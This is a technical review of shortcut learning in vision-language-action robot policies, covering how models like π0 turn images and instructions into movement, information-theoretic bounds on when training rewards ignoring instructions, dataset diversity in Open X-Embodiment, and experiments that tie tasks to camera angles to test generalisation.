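# Shortcut learning in robot policies that see and take instructions, and whether changes of architecture cure it

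## How these policies are built and what counts as a shortcut

A robot policy is a program that converts sensor readings into a robot's next movements. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that works from camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the bowl on the plate". Engineers usually start from a vision-language model, a neural network that has already learned from images and text on the web, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. They expect a network that can find a bowl in a photograph to be able to steer a gripper to one after this training.

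Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that VLAs can succeed in over 90 per cent of trials on the tasks they trained on and still fail once a change calls for a different movement. One cause is shortcut learning, in which the policy relies on a feature that accompanied the right action in the training recordings but does not determine it. The policy may infer its task from how the room looks and ignore the instruction, or send the arm to where an object stood in training even though the object has moved. Some proposed remedies change the data or the training objective. Others change the architecture, mostly by altering the routes along which images and words affect the robot's movements, so this section first describes the usual routes.

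### From images and words to movement

One example is π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that Black, Brown and colleagues introduced in *π0* (2024). It takes in two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's current joint angles. A vision encoder divides each image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. An image usually yields a few hundred vectors, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). The model also splits the instruction into words and parts of words and turns each into a vector. Engineers call all these vectors tokens.

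The image and text tokens then pass through the backbone, the pretrained vision-language model inside the VLA. In π0, this is PaliGemma, which has three billion parameters. Each layer updates the tokens by attention, which gives every token a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. The layer computes each weight from how well the contents of two tokens match. After a few layers, the token for an image patch can therefore also carry information about the instruction, for instance that the patch shows the requested object. This link between the words of an instruction and the object they name in the current image is called grounding.

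A second, much smaller network, called the action expert, converts the backbone's internal states into continuous movements. In π0 it has about 300 million parameters and produces 50 successive actions at once, which together are called an action chunk. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that chunks typically cover half a second to two seconds of movement. On its faster robots, π0 carries out 25 of the 50 actions, which takes half a second, and then computes a new chunk from new images.

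The action expert builds the chunk by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into an action step by step. Write A for the chunk that a human demonstrated and ε for random noise of the same size. Training mixes the two in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

x(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The action expert receives this mixture, the value of τ and the backbone's states, and learns to predict the velocity v = A − ε, which points from the noise towards the demonstration. (Black and colleagues print ε − A, but their own procedure for generating actions works only with the sign given here.) When the robot runs, generation starts from pure noise at τ = 0 and takes ten steps, each x(τ + 0.1) = x(τ) + 0.1v. Many demonstrations could have produced the same mixture, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is an average of A − ε over all demonstrations that fit the mixture, the images and the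 instruction. Any input that narrows down the demonstrated movement therefore lowers the error, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

Several experiments on trained policies depend on the attention mask, a table that determines which tokens can receive information from which others. In π0, the mask has three blocks, in this order: images and instruction, joint angles, and noisy actions. Tokens can attend to their own block and earlier blocks, but not later ones. The instruction can therefore reach the action tokens directly or through the image tokens. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, call these routes the direct pathway and the grounding pathway. An experimenter can close either pathway in a trained network by blocking the relevant connections in the mask, and then observe where the arm goes.

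Other VLAs vary these parts. OpenVLA has no action expert. It divides the range of each movement dimension into bins, assigns the bins to rarely used tokens in the language model's vocabulary, and generates an action as if it were text, one token at a time. SmolVLA keeps the action expert but alternates layers in which the actions draw on the backbone with layers in which they draw only on each other (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025, *SmolVLA*). It also discards the upper half of the backbone's layers to save computation.

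### Learning from demonstrations

VLAs learn mainly by imitation. A human operator steers the robot through a task, and the recording stores the images, joint angles and actions at every moment, together with an instruction that describes the task. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The older name for this procedure is behavioural cloning. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the objective as the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over the demonstrations, where a is the action chunk, o the observation and ℓ the instruction. The objective has no term for whether the arm reached the object named in the instruction, so a policy scores equally well whether it produces the recorded movement for a good reason or a bad one.

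Training usually has two phases. π0 first learned from over 10,000 hours of varied recordings. Its developers then fine-tuned it for particular jobs on smaller, deliberately narrow sets, from about five hours for the simplest jobs to a hundred or more for the hardest.

The large collections are also narrow, though less obviously. Once an operator has mounted a camera, laid out a table and practised a movement, repeating it is easy, but a new room or camera position means setting up again. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main reason scenes and viewpoints vary so little within each dataset, and adds that collectors usually choose a short list of skills beforehand. A large collection pools many such datasets from different laboratories, so most of its variety is between datasets rather than within them.

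Recordings from hobbyists and small laboratories come from more varied places, including homes, but their instructions can be vague or missing. Shukor and colleagues drew on 481 community datasets and found some with instructions as vague as "Hold" or "Up", and some with none. They used a vision-language model to write new descriptions. Without these, a policy could learn what the operator was doing only from the image.

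### Shortcut learning and its history in robotics

The idea of shortcut learning is older than VLAs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In the paper's classification, some rules fit only the training examples. Shortcuts also work on new examples from the same source, but fail out-of-distribution, that is, when test conditions differ from those in the training data. The remaining rules work out-of-distribution too.

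A small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons illustrates shortcut learning. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each separated the two classes perfectly, so no test on pictures of the same kind could show which of them the network used. When the shapes appeared in other corners, its accuracy dropped to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

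The network in that example was fully connected, with separate weights for every position in the image. According to a footnote, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, could not have taken the location shortcut. Changing the architecture can therefore prevent a shortcut completely, though a convolutional network could still have counted white pixels. Geirhos and colleagues list architecture as one of four influences on the rule a network learns, along with the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. They also warn that simply enlarging a dataset rarely removes shortcuts.

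In robot learning, the problem first appeared in driving. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recordings almost perfectly but is useless on the road, because the light is an effect of braking. The same network drives well when the dashboard is masked out. The paper reproduces the effect in video games by printing the player's previous action on the screen. In Pong, the policy with this extra information predicted unseen recordings better than the policy without it, but played worse.

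Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, narrowed the diagnosis to policies that repeat their previous action. In one recording, a driver waits at a red light and accelerates when it turns green. A policy that infers the last action from the last two camera frames and repeats it is wrong only at the moment the car sets off, but when the policy drives the car itself, it never sets off.

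In these cases the misleading cue is a trace of the driver's or player's own past behaviour. A VLA also receives an instruction, and it can follow a cue instead. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) formalises this using T for the task that the instruction specifies, U for the visual information needed to carry it out, Z for an irrelevant visual cue and A for the action. The intended policy is π(A | U, T). The shortcut policy replaces the task with the cue, giving π(A | U, Z). If training always paired task 1 with cue 1 and task 2 with cue 2, a crossed test pairs task 1 with cue 2 or task 2 with cue 1. The shortcut rate is the share of crossed tests in which the policy attempts the task that was paired with the cue in training. An episode can also end in neither success nor shortcut, for example when the arm misses everything, so a low success rate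 alone does not show that a policy follows the cue.

### A cup and a spoon

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the different shortcuts. A laboratory records two tasks equally often at one table. The camera is always on the left for "lift the cup" and on the right for "push the spoon". Both objects are on the table throughout, with the cup at the back and the spoon at the front.

A policy with a scene shortcut chooses its task based on how the scene looks. For example, when it sees the table from the left and is told to push the spoon, it lifts the cup instead. Gerigk and colleagues define a shortcut this way, and *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) describes much the same failure, which it calls a vision shortcut.

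A policy with an instruction shortcut responds to the words only by recalling a place, such as the back of the table for "cup" and the front for "spoon". The definition with T and Z does not cover this failure, because the instruction is a relevant input that the policy misuses. Chen and colleagues give a formula that does. A grounded policy has the form π(a | g(s, r(ℓ))), where r(ℓ) is the object that instruction ℓ refers to and g finds what that object requires in scene s. The shortcut has the form π(a | k(ℓ)), where k(ℓ) is the training instruction most similar to ℓ, so the action no longer depends on the scene. They present the second formula as an idealisation. Real policies still use vision to adjust the arm, and may accurately grasp whatever is now in the remembered place.

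Moving the cup does not distinguish these two shortcuts, because a policy that takes its destination from the left-hand view and one that takes it from the word "cup" both go to the back of the table. A better test is to keep the left-hand view, move the spoon to the middle of the table and request the spoon. A policy using the scene shortcut then goes to the cup, one using the instruction shortcut goes to the empty front edge, and one that has grounded the word goes to the middle. Zhang and colleagues apply this logic to real policies but make the two changes separately. In one test they relocate the requested object, and in the other they request a different object in an unchanged scene. They measure the reach rate instead of whole-task success, which would not distinguish a wrong destination from a clumsy grasp. The reach rate is the share of episodes in which the gripper first closes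 on the requested object, or first touches it where the task needs no grasp.

In the object-skill shortcut, the policy chooses its movement by the object it sees instead of the movement the instruction names. For example, a policy trained to push spoons finds the spoon when told to lift it, but then pushes it. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests for this shortcut by training a robot to rotate a carrot and to move a banana backwards, then asking it to rotate the banana.

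### New instructions and new scenes

A claim that a policy "generalises" can refer to any of several tests. The table starts from the recorded case, "lift the cup" seen from the left, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Example | Would the recorded movement still succeed? | Telltale failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New instruction:** reworded | "raise the cup" | Yes | None specific to a shortcut |
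| Another known task in a familiar scene | "push the spoon" | No | Lifts the cup: scene shortcut |
| Known skill with another known object | "lift the spoon" | No | Pushes the spoon: object-skill shortcut |
| Unseen object | "lift the fork", with a fork added | No | Several explanations, including failure to recognise a fork |
| **New scene:** background | A different tablecloth | Yes | Reliance on the background |
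| Camera | A view from above, never used in training | Yes | Reliance on the viewpoint |
| Object positions | The cup moved to the middle | No | Goes to the back: instruction or scene shortcut |

The third column uses a distinction from Chen and colleagues, who call a change a nuisance if the familiar movement still works and counterfactual if success now requires a different one. A policy can handle every nuisance change in the table and still have all its shortcuts. An average over both kinds of test can therefore look reassuring even when the policy fails whenever the task requires a different movement.

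Each counterfactual test rules out a different shortcut. If the policy correctly pushes the spoon in the left-hand view, it has used the instruction. But if the spoon is at the front as always, the policy may have remembered that position without locating the spoon. If the policy finds the cup after someone has moved it, it has used the image. But it may have inferred the task from the camera angle, in which case it would have lifted the cup whatever the instruction. Only a test that changes the instruction and the object's position together rules out both shortcuts.

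### The models and test beds that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of models, including π0, the 2024 model described above. Its 2025 successor from the same company, π0.5, learned from a wider mixture of data that includes web images, object locations and spoken guidance from human supervisors. It can also generate a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", before it computes the movement. OpenVLA is an open model with seven billion parameters that generates actions as tokens. SmolVLA, from Hugging Face, is a compact model that learned from fewer than 30,000 community recordings and can be trained on a single graphics processor.

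Open X-Embodiment, which is used for training rather than testing, pools over a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot from many laboratories. SimplerEnv simulates some of the set-ups used in such recordings, so that researchers can test a policy without the physical robot. RoboCasa simulates household tasks in kitchens.

LIBERO, the most common test bed, simulates a single robot arm and includes demonstrations. Four of its suites recur, each with ten tasks. The Spatial tasks vary where the requested bowl is, the Object tasks vary which item the robot must pick up, the Goal tasks vary what it must do, and the Long tasks each combine several steps. A policy needs the instruction to tell the Goal tasks apart because all ten share one scene, whereas in the other three suites the layout of the scene is usually enough to identify the task. LIBERO-PRO is a variant that rewords the instructions,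 changes how objects look, swaps their positions or changes what the robot is asked to do.

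## Theory: why the data reward ignoring the instruction

In the hypothetical laboratory with the cup and the spoon, the camera angle always matches the instruction, so a policy can reproduce every recording without using the instruction. Real datasets are less extreme. We can use information theory to calculate how much a policy gains in training from the instruction when the scene reveals most of the task but not all of it.

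### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all possible values x, and the result is in bits. Two equally likely instructions have an entropy of 1 bit, ten equally likely instructions have log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, and an instruction that never varies has 0 bits. If one of two instructions occurs 99 per cent of the time, the entropy is 0.08 bits. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

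Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is symmetric, so knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y by the same amount. The conditional version, I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z), is the reduction when Z is already known. If a is the action, ℓ the instruction and v the image, I(a; ℓ | v) is how much the instruction adds to a prediction of the action from the image. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) uses a similar quantity to define when extra wording about how to perform a task is informative. The wording must reduce uncertainty about the successful action even when the image and the task are already known.

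### How much the instruction can lower the loss

Several proposals for new VLA designs start from an upper limit on I(a; ℓ | v). Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, derived it to motivate a policy called BayesVLA. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, and Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use the same limit. Because mutual information is symmetric, one can calculate it from the side of the instruction:

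I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The subtracted term is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image and the action are known. It cannot be negative, so the inequality holds. If the image leaves little doubt about the instruction, the instruction can add little information about the action.

Suppose a policy is trained to minimise the average of −log π(a | v, ℓ). The lowest loss it can reach is H(a | v, ℓ), or H(a | v) if it receives only the image. Ignoring the instruction therefore raises the lowest achievable loss by I(a; ℓ | v), which is at most H(ℓ | v).

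Suppose the laboratory uses the "wrong" camera in 1 per cent of its recordings of each task. Then H(ℓ | v) is 0.08 bits, and if the two movements never look alike, the penalty for ignoring the instruction is also 0.08 bits. The penalty would be 0.47 bits if the laboratory used the wrong camera 10 per cent of the time, and 1 bit if it used each camera equally for both tasks.

The 0.08 bits is an average over very unequal cases. When the camera views the table from the left, the best vision-only policy gives the cup movement a probability of 0.99 and the spoon movement 0.01. Compared with a policy that follows the instruction, its loss is 0.015 bits higher in 99 recordings out of 100 and 6.6 bits higher in the remaining one. Training averages over all these recordings. But a user who asks for the spoon when the camera is on the left always gets the high-loss case, and the arm goes to the cup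 99 times out of 100.

The bound in bits applies to policies that assign probabilities to actions, as OpenVLA does. It does not apply to π0 and other flow-matching policies, which minimise a squared error. But under any loss, if the image completely determines the instruction, adding the instruction cannot improve the best prediction. Only experiments can show how close real data come to this case. Lian and colleagues trained a flow-matching VLA on two large collections of real recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal, once with the instruction and once without. The loss was 0.08 with the instruction and over 60 per cent higher, at 0.13, without it. Lian and colleagues describe these losses as comparable, but the difference suggests that the instruction improved prediction in these data.

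### Many frames and one instruction

Xu and colleagues (2025) give a second reason for shortcuts. A demonstration with T frames contains T images and T actions but only one instruction, so they count the visual and action data as T times as diverse as the language. They argue that this imbalance encourages a model to predict actions from visual cues. Xu and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument and move directly from it to assuming that H(ℓ | v) is small.

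The two premises are separate. If ten tasks are each filmed in a different room, the image determines the instruction, so H(ℓ | v) = 0 even if each demonstration is a single frame. If all ten tasks start from the same scene, the first image leaves 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the instruction, no matter how many frames follow.

Every demonstration in the LIBERO suites pairs many frames with one instruction, but only the Goal suite has ten tasks in one scene. Lian and colleagues trained a VLA on all four suites with the instruction hidden and compared it with the same model given instructions. Without instructions, it succeeded in 90.2 per cent of trials on Spatial (97.8 with instructions), 99.6 per cent on Object (98.8) and 86.0 per cent on Long (92.0). On Goal it succeeded in only 9.8 per cent (97.4), about what a policy would score by picking one of the ten tasks at random and performing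 it well. The uncertainty that the scene leaves about the task can explain this difference, but the ratio of frames to instructions cannot.

The number of frames does matter indirectly. Once the arm has moved some distance towards the drawer, the image reveals the task. Suppose each of the ten tasks takes 200 frames and the arm's direction reveals the task after the first 20. The uncertainty about the task is 3.32 bits for those 20 frames and zero for the other 180, an average of 0.33 bits per frame. Adding another 200 frames to the end of each demonstration would halve the average. A vision-only policy would still choose the wrong task nine times out of ten, because it has to choose at the beginning. Wen and colleagues' driving policy, which never set off at the green light, failed for a similar reason.

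Counting frames also overstates visual diversity. Xing and colleagues measured the variety of robot data using only the first image of each episode, because later frames usually differ little from it.

A small number of distinct instructions creates a different problem. A policy trained on the Goal suite must use the instruction, but with only ten sentences to tell apart it can still take the instruction shortcut, which the bound does not cover. A mirror image of the bound does. With p for the position of the requested object,

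I(a; p | ℓ) ≤ H(p | ℓ)

If the cup always stands at the back of the table, the right-hand side is zero, and a policy gains nothing in training by checking where the cup is. If the laboratory puts the cup in either of two places equally often, the policy can gain up to 1 bit by checking. A dataset can therefore reward attention to the instruction without rewarding attention to the object's location, or the reverse. Recording several tasks in each scene penalizes the scene shortcut, and moving the objects penalizes the instruction shortcut. Neither bound covers words that never occurred in training, such as "fork".

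Lian and colleagues tried to measure H(ℓ | v) on the Goal suite by recording how well a trained VLA predicts the instruction from the image. They used the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log p over the tokens (words and word parts) of the true instruction. The ordinary model scored 8.51 nats per token and LangForce scored 9.47 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They interpret the lower figure as a sign that the ordinary model had become overconfident about the task. But ten equally likely instructions have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for the whole sentence, so 8.51 nats for each token mostly measures how badly the model predicts text after robot training. The true H(ℓ | v) is a property of the recordings and is the same for both models.

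### Pooling datasets from different laboratories

A careful operator in one laboratory can film every task from every camera. Xing and colleagues analysed collections that pool data from several laboratories, each with its own tasks and cameras. They separated the factors behind each observation into relevant ones (u), such as the instruction and the objects' positions, and irrelevant ones (z), such as the viewpoint and the background.

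Their Proposition 3.1 covers two sub-datasets of equal size that share no values of u and no values of z. Within each sub-dataset, u and z are independent. The uncertainty about u then has two parts: one bit for which sub-dataset an episode comes from, and the average uncertainty within a sub-dataset:

H(u) = 1 + [H(u₁) + H(u₂)] / 2

The same holds for z. Knowing z reveals the sub-dataset, which is one bit of information about u, and reveals nothing further because the factors are independent from there on. So I(u; z) = 1 bit. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average of the two entropies to get a normalised mutual information between 0 and 1:

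2 I(u; z) / [H(u) + H(z)] = 4 / (C + 4)

Here C, the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(z₁) + H(z₂), measures their diversity. The table applies the formula to equally likely tasks and camera positions. Its last column shows the uncertainty about the task when the camera position is known. If the image reveals nothing else about the task, this is the H(ℓ | v) in the earlier bound.

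| Tasks in each sub-dataset | Camera positions in each | C | Normalised mutual information | Mutual information | Uncertainty about the task, given the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 | 4 | 4 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 4 | 1 | 4 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 4 | 4 | 8 bits | 1/3 | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Xing and colleagues conclude that diversity within sub-datasets weakens the spurious correlation. The normalised mutual information does fall from 1 to 1/3, but the mutual information itself stays at one bit, because the camera image always reveals which sub-dataset an episode belongs to. Diversity only makes that bit a smaller share of the total information.

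The two middle rows have the same normalised value, 1/2, but show that the kind of diversity matters. When each sub-dataset has four tasks and one camera position, a policy that ignores the instruction has to guess among the four tasks. When each has one task and four camera positions, the policy can identify the task from the camera position alone. By the earlier bound, adding camera positions therefore gives a policy no reason to use the instruction. In the simulated experiments, however, a wider range of viewpoints did reduce reliance on the camera position, so the explanation must involve how networks learn as well as how much information the data contain.

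### Diversity and fragmentation in Open X-Embodiment

To see whether real collections resemble this model, Xing and colleagues examined 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment that several VLA developers have used for training. They passed the first image of each episode through two pretrained vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and the instructions through CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Each image or instruction becomes a vector of length 1. The diversity of a sub-dataset is

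1 / E[exp(−t ‖x − y‖²)]

where x and y are the vectors of two randomly drawn episodes, E is the average over such pairs, and t controls how alike two vectors must be to count as similar. If all images are identical, the diversity is 1. If they form k equally large, tight clusters that lie far apart, two random images fall into the same cluster with probability 1/k, and the diversity is about k. The measure therefore works roughly as a count of distinct kinds of scene.

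Every sub-dataset was much less diverse, in both images and text, than standard collections of web images and captions such as ImageNet and COCO. DROID, a recent robot dataset whose developers set out to increase variety, was still several orders of magnitude less diverse than these collections. The size of these gaps depends heavily on the exponential in the diversity measure. At t = 20, the setting used in the comparison, a dataset whose pairs all have a squared distance of 1.35 scores about 1,100 times as high as one whose pairs all have a squared distance of 1.

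The disparity between sub-datasets uses the same formula, but the two episodes come from different sub-datasets. Open X-Embodiment had lower disparity than the web collections when t was small and higher disparity when t was large. Most robot scenes are indoor tabletops, so they look broadly alike, but two laboratories almost never have nearly identical scenes. The instructions also rarely coincide. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset, and only 13 of the 351 pairs of sub-datasets (3.7 per cent) have any task in common. Most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten distinct tasks.

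This fits the premise of separate sub-datasets well. The other premise, that relevant and irrelevant factors are independent within each sub-dataset, is less well supported. In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, one of the 27, the background changed as people moved about, and these changes coincided with changes of task. CMU Stretch consists of separate scenes, each with its own tasks. A policy can learn shortcuts from either sub-dataset alone, without any differences between laboratories. Language Table also splits into visual clusters, because the lighting changed from time to time, but the tasks did not change with it, so the clusters cannot be used to predict the task.

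The image vectors also mix the two kinds of factor, because they reflect both the objects on the table and the background. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the diversity of relevant factors such as object positions.

### What overlap between datasets achieves

Their Proposition 3.2 concerns sub-datasets that share some tasks or viewpoints. It gives an upper limit on the normalised mutual information:

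1 − C / (C + 4 − K)

K measures the overlap between the sub-datasets. It is the sum, over every value of u or z that occurs in both, of that value's probabilities in the first and second sub-datasets. K is 0 if the sub-datasets share no values, which gives the formula of Proposition 3.1 again. If every value occurs in both, K is 4 and the limit is zero for any C above zero, so the correlation should vanish.

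The normalised mutual information between camera position and task does not always vanish. Suppose both laboratories record the cup and the spoon from the left and from the right. The first laboratory records the cup in 90 per cent of its episodes and films from the left in 90 per cent, choosing the two independently. The second does the reverse, with 10 per cent cup and 10 per cent left. Every value occurs in both sub-datasets, so K = 4 and the proposition gives a limit of 0. But in the pooled data, the cup occurs with the left camera in (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41 per cent of episodes, and the spoon occurs with the right camera in another 41 per cent. Guessing the task from the camera position is therefore correct 82 per cent of the time, and the normalised mutual information is about 0.32. With frequencies of 99 and 1 per cent it would be about 0.86, and the stated limit would still be 0.

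The error is in the appendix that contains the proof. There, Xing and colleagues set the contribution of every shared value to the mutual information to zero, on the grounds that u and z are independent within each sub-dataset. Independence within each part does not give independence in the mixture. For a given pair of values, the contribution vanishes only if

[p₁(u) − p₂(u)] × [p₁(z) − p₂(z)] = 0

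where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities in the two sub-datasets. The proposition is correct if every shared value is equally frequent in both. For someone planning a data collection, this is a substantial condition. A few episodes of each laboratory's tasks filmed from the other's viewpoint satisfy the proposition as printed, but the viewpoint remains a good predictor of the task until the proportions are balanced.

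### Why networks might learn the visual difference first

When the camera image and the instruction always indicate the same task, a policy can identify the task from either with the same training loss. Xing and colleagues expect a network to learn the feature with greater variance first, which might lead the policy to rely on the image. In Open X-Embodiment, the image vectors of different sub-datasets lie further apart than the text vectors, and so have greater variance, because laboratories look different but use similar phrases for similar skills.

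The supporting argument uses a linear model that predicts an action y from features u and z as ω₁u + ω₂z plus a constant, and learns by gradient descent on the squared error. If both weights start at zero, the first step changes each weight in proportion to the covariance of its feature with y. Moving the sub-datasets t times as far apart in one feature multiplies that covariance by about t.

For example, let y be +1 for the cup movement and −1 for the spoon movement. The instruction feature u is ±1 and the camera feature z is ±10, and their signs always match y. After the first training step, the weight on the camera feature is ten times the weight on the instruction feature. The camera feature is also ten times as large, so it contributes a hundred times as much to the prediction. Every later step changes the two weights in the same ratio, so at the end of training the camera feature supplies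 100/101 of the output and the instruction feature 1/101. In a crossed test, where the two features have opposite signs, the model produces the movement that matches the camera feature.

The paper analyses only the first step, and the eventual outcome depends on whether the camera always agrees with the task. If the camera disagrees with the task in 10 per cent of the recordings while the instruction is always right, only the weights ω₁ = 1 and ω₂ = 0 give zero error. A linear model that trains for long enough reaches these weights whatever the scale of the camera feature. The camera feature's greater variance then makes the model learn the shortcut faster at first, but the model keeps relying on it only if training stops early.

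Networks with nonlinear layers may not recover in the same way. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished how well a feature predicts the answer from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They generated data with two features that often, but not always, agreed, and made one of them more available by multiplying it by a constant. Linear models showed little bias towards the larger feature, but networks with a single nonlinear layer were biased towards it, and deeper networks were more so. When the multiplier was large enough, networks relied more on the larger feature even though it predicted the answer less well. A standard image classifier, given pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, likewise relied on the larger shape even when its colour predicted the answer less well.

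Hermann and colleagues also proved, for a simplified two-layer network, that differences in feature scale produce no bias if the network is linear, but that a nonlinear network favours the larger of two equally predictive features. So there is good evidence for Xing and colleagues' conclusion, though their linear model cannot explain a bias that persists when the cues sometimes disagree.

Work on image classification separately supports their claim about the order of learning. *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) found a correlation of 0.85 between the orders in which deep linear networks and nonlinear networks learned the same examples. Networks learned an example earlier if a linear classifier could recognise it from the few directions in which the data vary most.

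A network with two kinds of input can also go through a phase of training in which it uses only one. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) analyses networks whose weights start near zero and finds that the statistics of the dataset determine which input the network learns to use first. This need not be the more useful input, and in a small demonstration task it was the one that lowered the loss less. If VLAs behave similarly, they could learn to use the images before the instruction even when the instruction is informative.

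That step from small networks to VLAs is uncertain. A VLA's backbone already represents images and text when robot training begins, so its weights do not start near zero. Xing and colleagues also measured visual distances with DINOv2 and SigLIP and textual distances with CLIP. Distances from different networks are hard to compare, and neither set measures how far apart two scenes or two instructions are in the states that the action expert receives.

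### A cheap shortcut and a learned one

Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude from their bound that training ends with a vision-only policy. Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that gradient descent from a randomly initialised action expert tends towards this policy because it has one input fewer and is therefore simpler. Neither paper derives this tendency. The bound compares the lowest losses that the two kinds of policy can reach and does not describe the path that training takes. A policy with fewer inputs is also not necessarily easier to learn, since it has to infer from the pixels what the instruction states.

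Lian and colleagues present the same conclusion through Bayes' rule:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

If the image already determines the instruction, the fraction is 1 and the full policy equals the vision-only prior, the distribution of actions predicted from the image alone. This holds for combinations of image and instruction that occur in the data. If the cues were perfectly matched in the data, a crossed test pairs an image with an instruction that never occurred with it, so p(ℓ | v) is zero and the fraction is 0/0, which is undefined. A network that obeys the instruction in the crossed test therefore fits the data as well as one that ignores it.

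Success on familiar tasks does not show whether a network has learned to follow instructions or to infer the task from the scene. In 24 RoboCasa tasks, Lian and colleagues found that a VLA trained without instructions succeeded in about 45 per cent of trials and the ordinary version in about 48 per cent. The ordinary version may have ignored its instructions, or it may have followed them where the scene alone was enough to identify the task. In SimplerEnv, whose simulated images look different from the real training recordings, the version trained without instructions scored close to zero and the ordinary version 55 per cent. The ordinary version was therefore not a vision-only policy there, though it may have learned other shortcuts. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of Open X-Embodiment does not identify which cues the policies trained on it exploit.

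## Experiments that plant a false cue in the training data

Researchers rarely know which irrelevant features a policy has picked up from a large collection of recordings. They can instead make a small training set that deliberately ties each task to an irrelevant cue, such as a camera angle. They train a policy on this set and run crossed tests, then change one property of the set, train again and repeat the tests. If the policy's behaviour changes by more than chance variation between training runs can explain, that property caused the change.

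### Camera angles tied to bowl positions

Xing and colleagues planted such a cue in LIBERO's Spatial suite. In every task, the arm puts a bowl on a red plate, and the instruction names where the bowl starts, such as the top drawer. The experimenters removed one of the two bowls from each original scene, divided the tasks between two sub-datasets, and gave each sub-dataset its own range of camera angles. They made 200 demonstrations per task by rendering 50 recorded movements from four random angles each.

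In the crossed tests, the bowl starts in a position from one sub-dataset, but the camera angle comes from the other. A policy that relies on the camera angle sends the arm to a place with no bowl, even though the bowl is visible and the instruction gives its location.

Because there is only one bowl, a policy can pass by going to the bowl it sees and ignoring the instruction. It can also pass by using only the instruction to recall a movement, because the bowl in the top drawer is where it was in training and the same movement works from any camera angle. The experiment detects reliance on the camera but not this instruction shortcut. To detect the instruction shortcut, researchers have to tie objects to locations instead. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, use a picking task with several objects. They increase the variety of object positions in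 stages, up to random placement over the whole workspace, and test policies on pairings of object and location that they left out of training.

Xing and colleagues had people score videos of the crossed tests. A trial scored 1 if the policy clearly attempted the task that matched the camera, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction (successfully or not), and 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, for instance if the arm headed for a point midway between the two places. The average is a shortcut score between 0 and 1, similar to a shortcut rate but with ambiguous trials counted as half.

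The experiments tested three policies. Diffusion Policy is a small network that receives images but no instruction. MiniVLA has under a billion parameters and generates actions as tokens, as OpenVLA does. Both were trained from scratch, while π0 started from its pretrained weights and was fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

When each sub-dataset had a narrow range of camera angles and the ranges were far apart, all three policies relied on the camera angle and never succeeded in the crossed tests. π0's earlier training on thousands of hours of robot recordings did not prevent this. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together lowered the shortcut score and eventually produced some successes. Increasing the number of bowl positions per sub-dataset from one to as many as five had the same effect on the two policies that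 receive instructions. The extra positions did not help Diffusion Policy, and Xing and colleagues suggest that without instructions the network could not learn which visual features mattered.

The shortcut score generally fell before successes appeared. On some training sets, a policy learned to head for the right place but not to complete the task. The experimenters chose the camera angles separately for each policy to capture the point at which its behaviour changed, so the results cannot be compared between policies to find the most robust one. The experiments also do not show how wide a range of cameras a laboratory needs.

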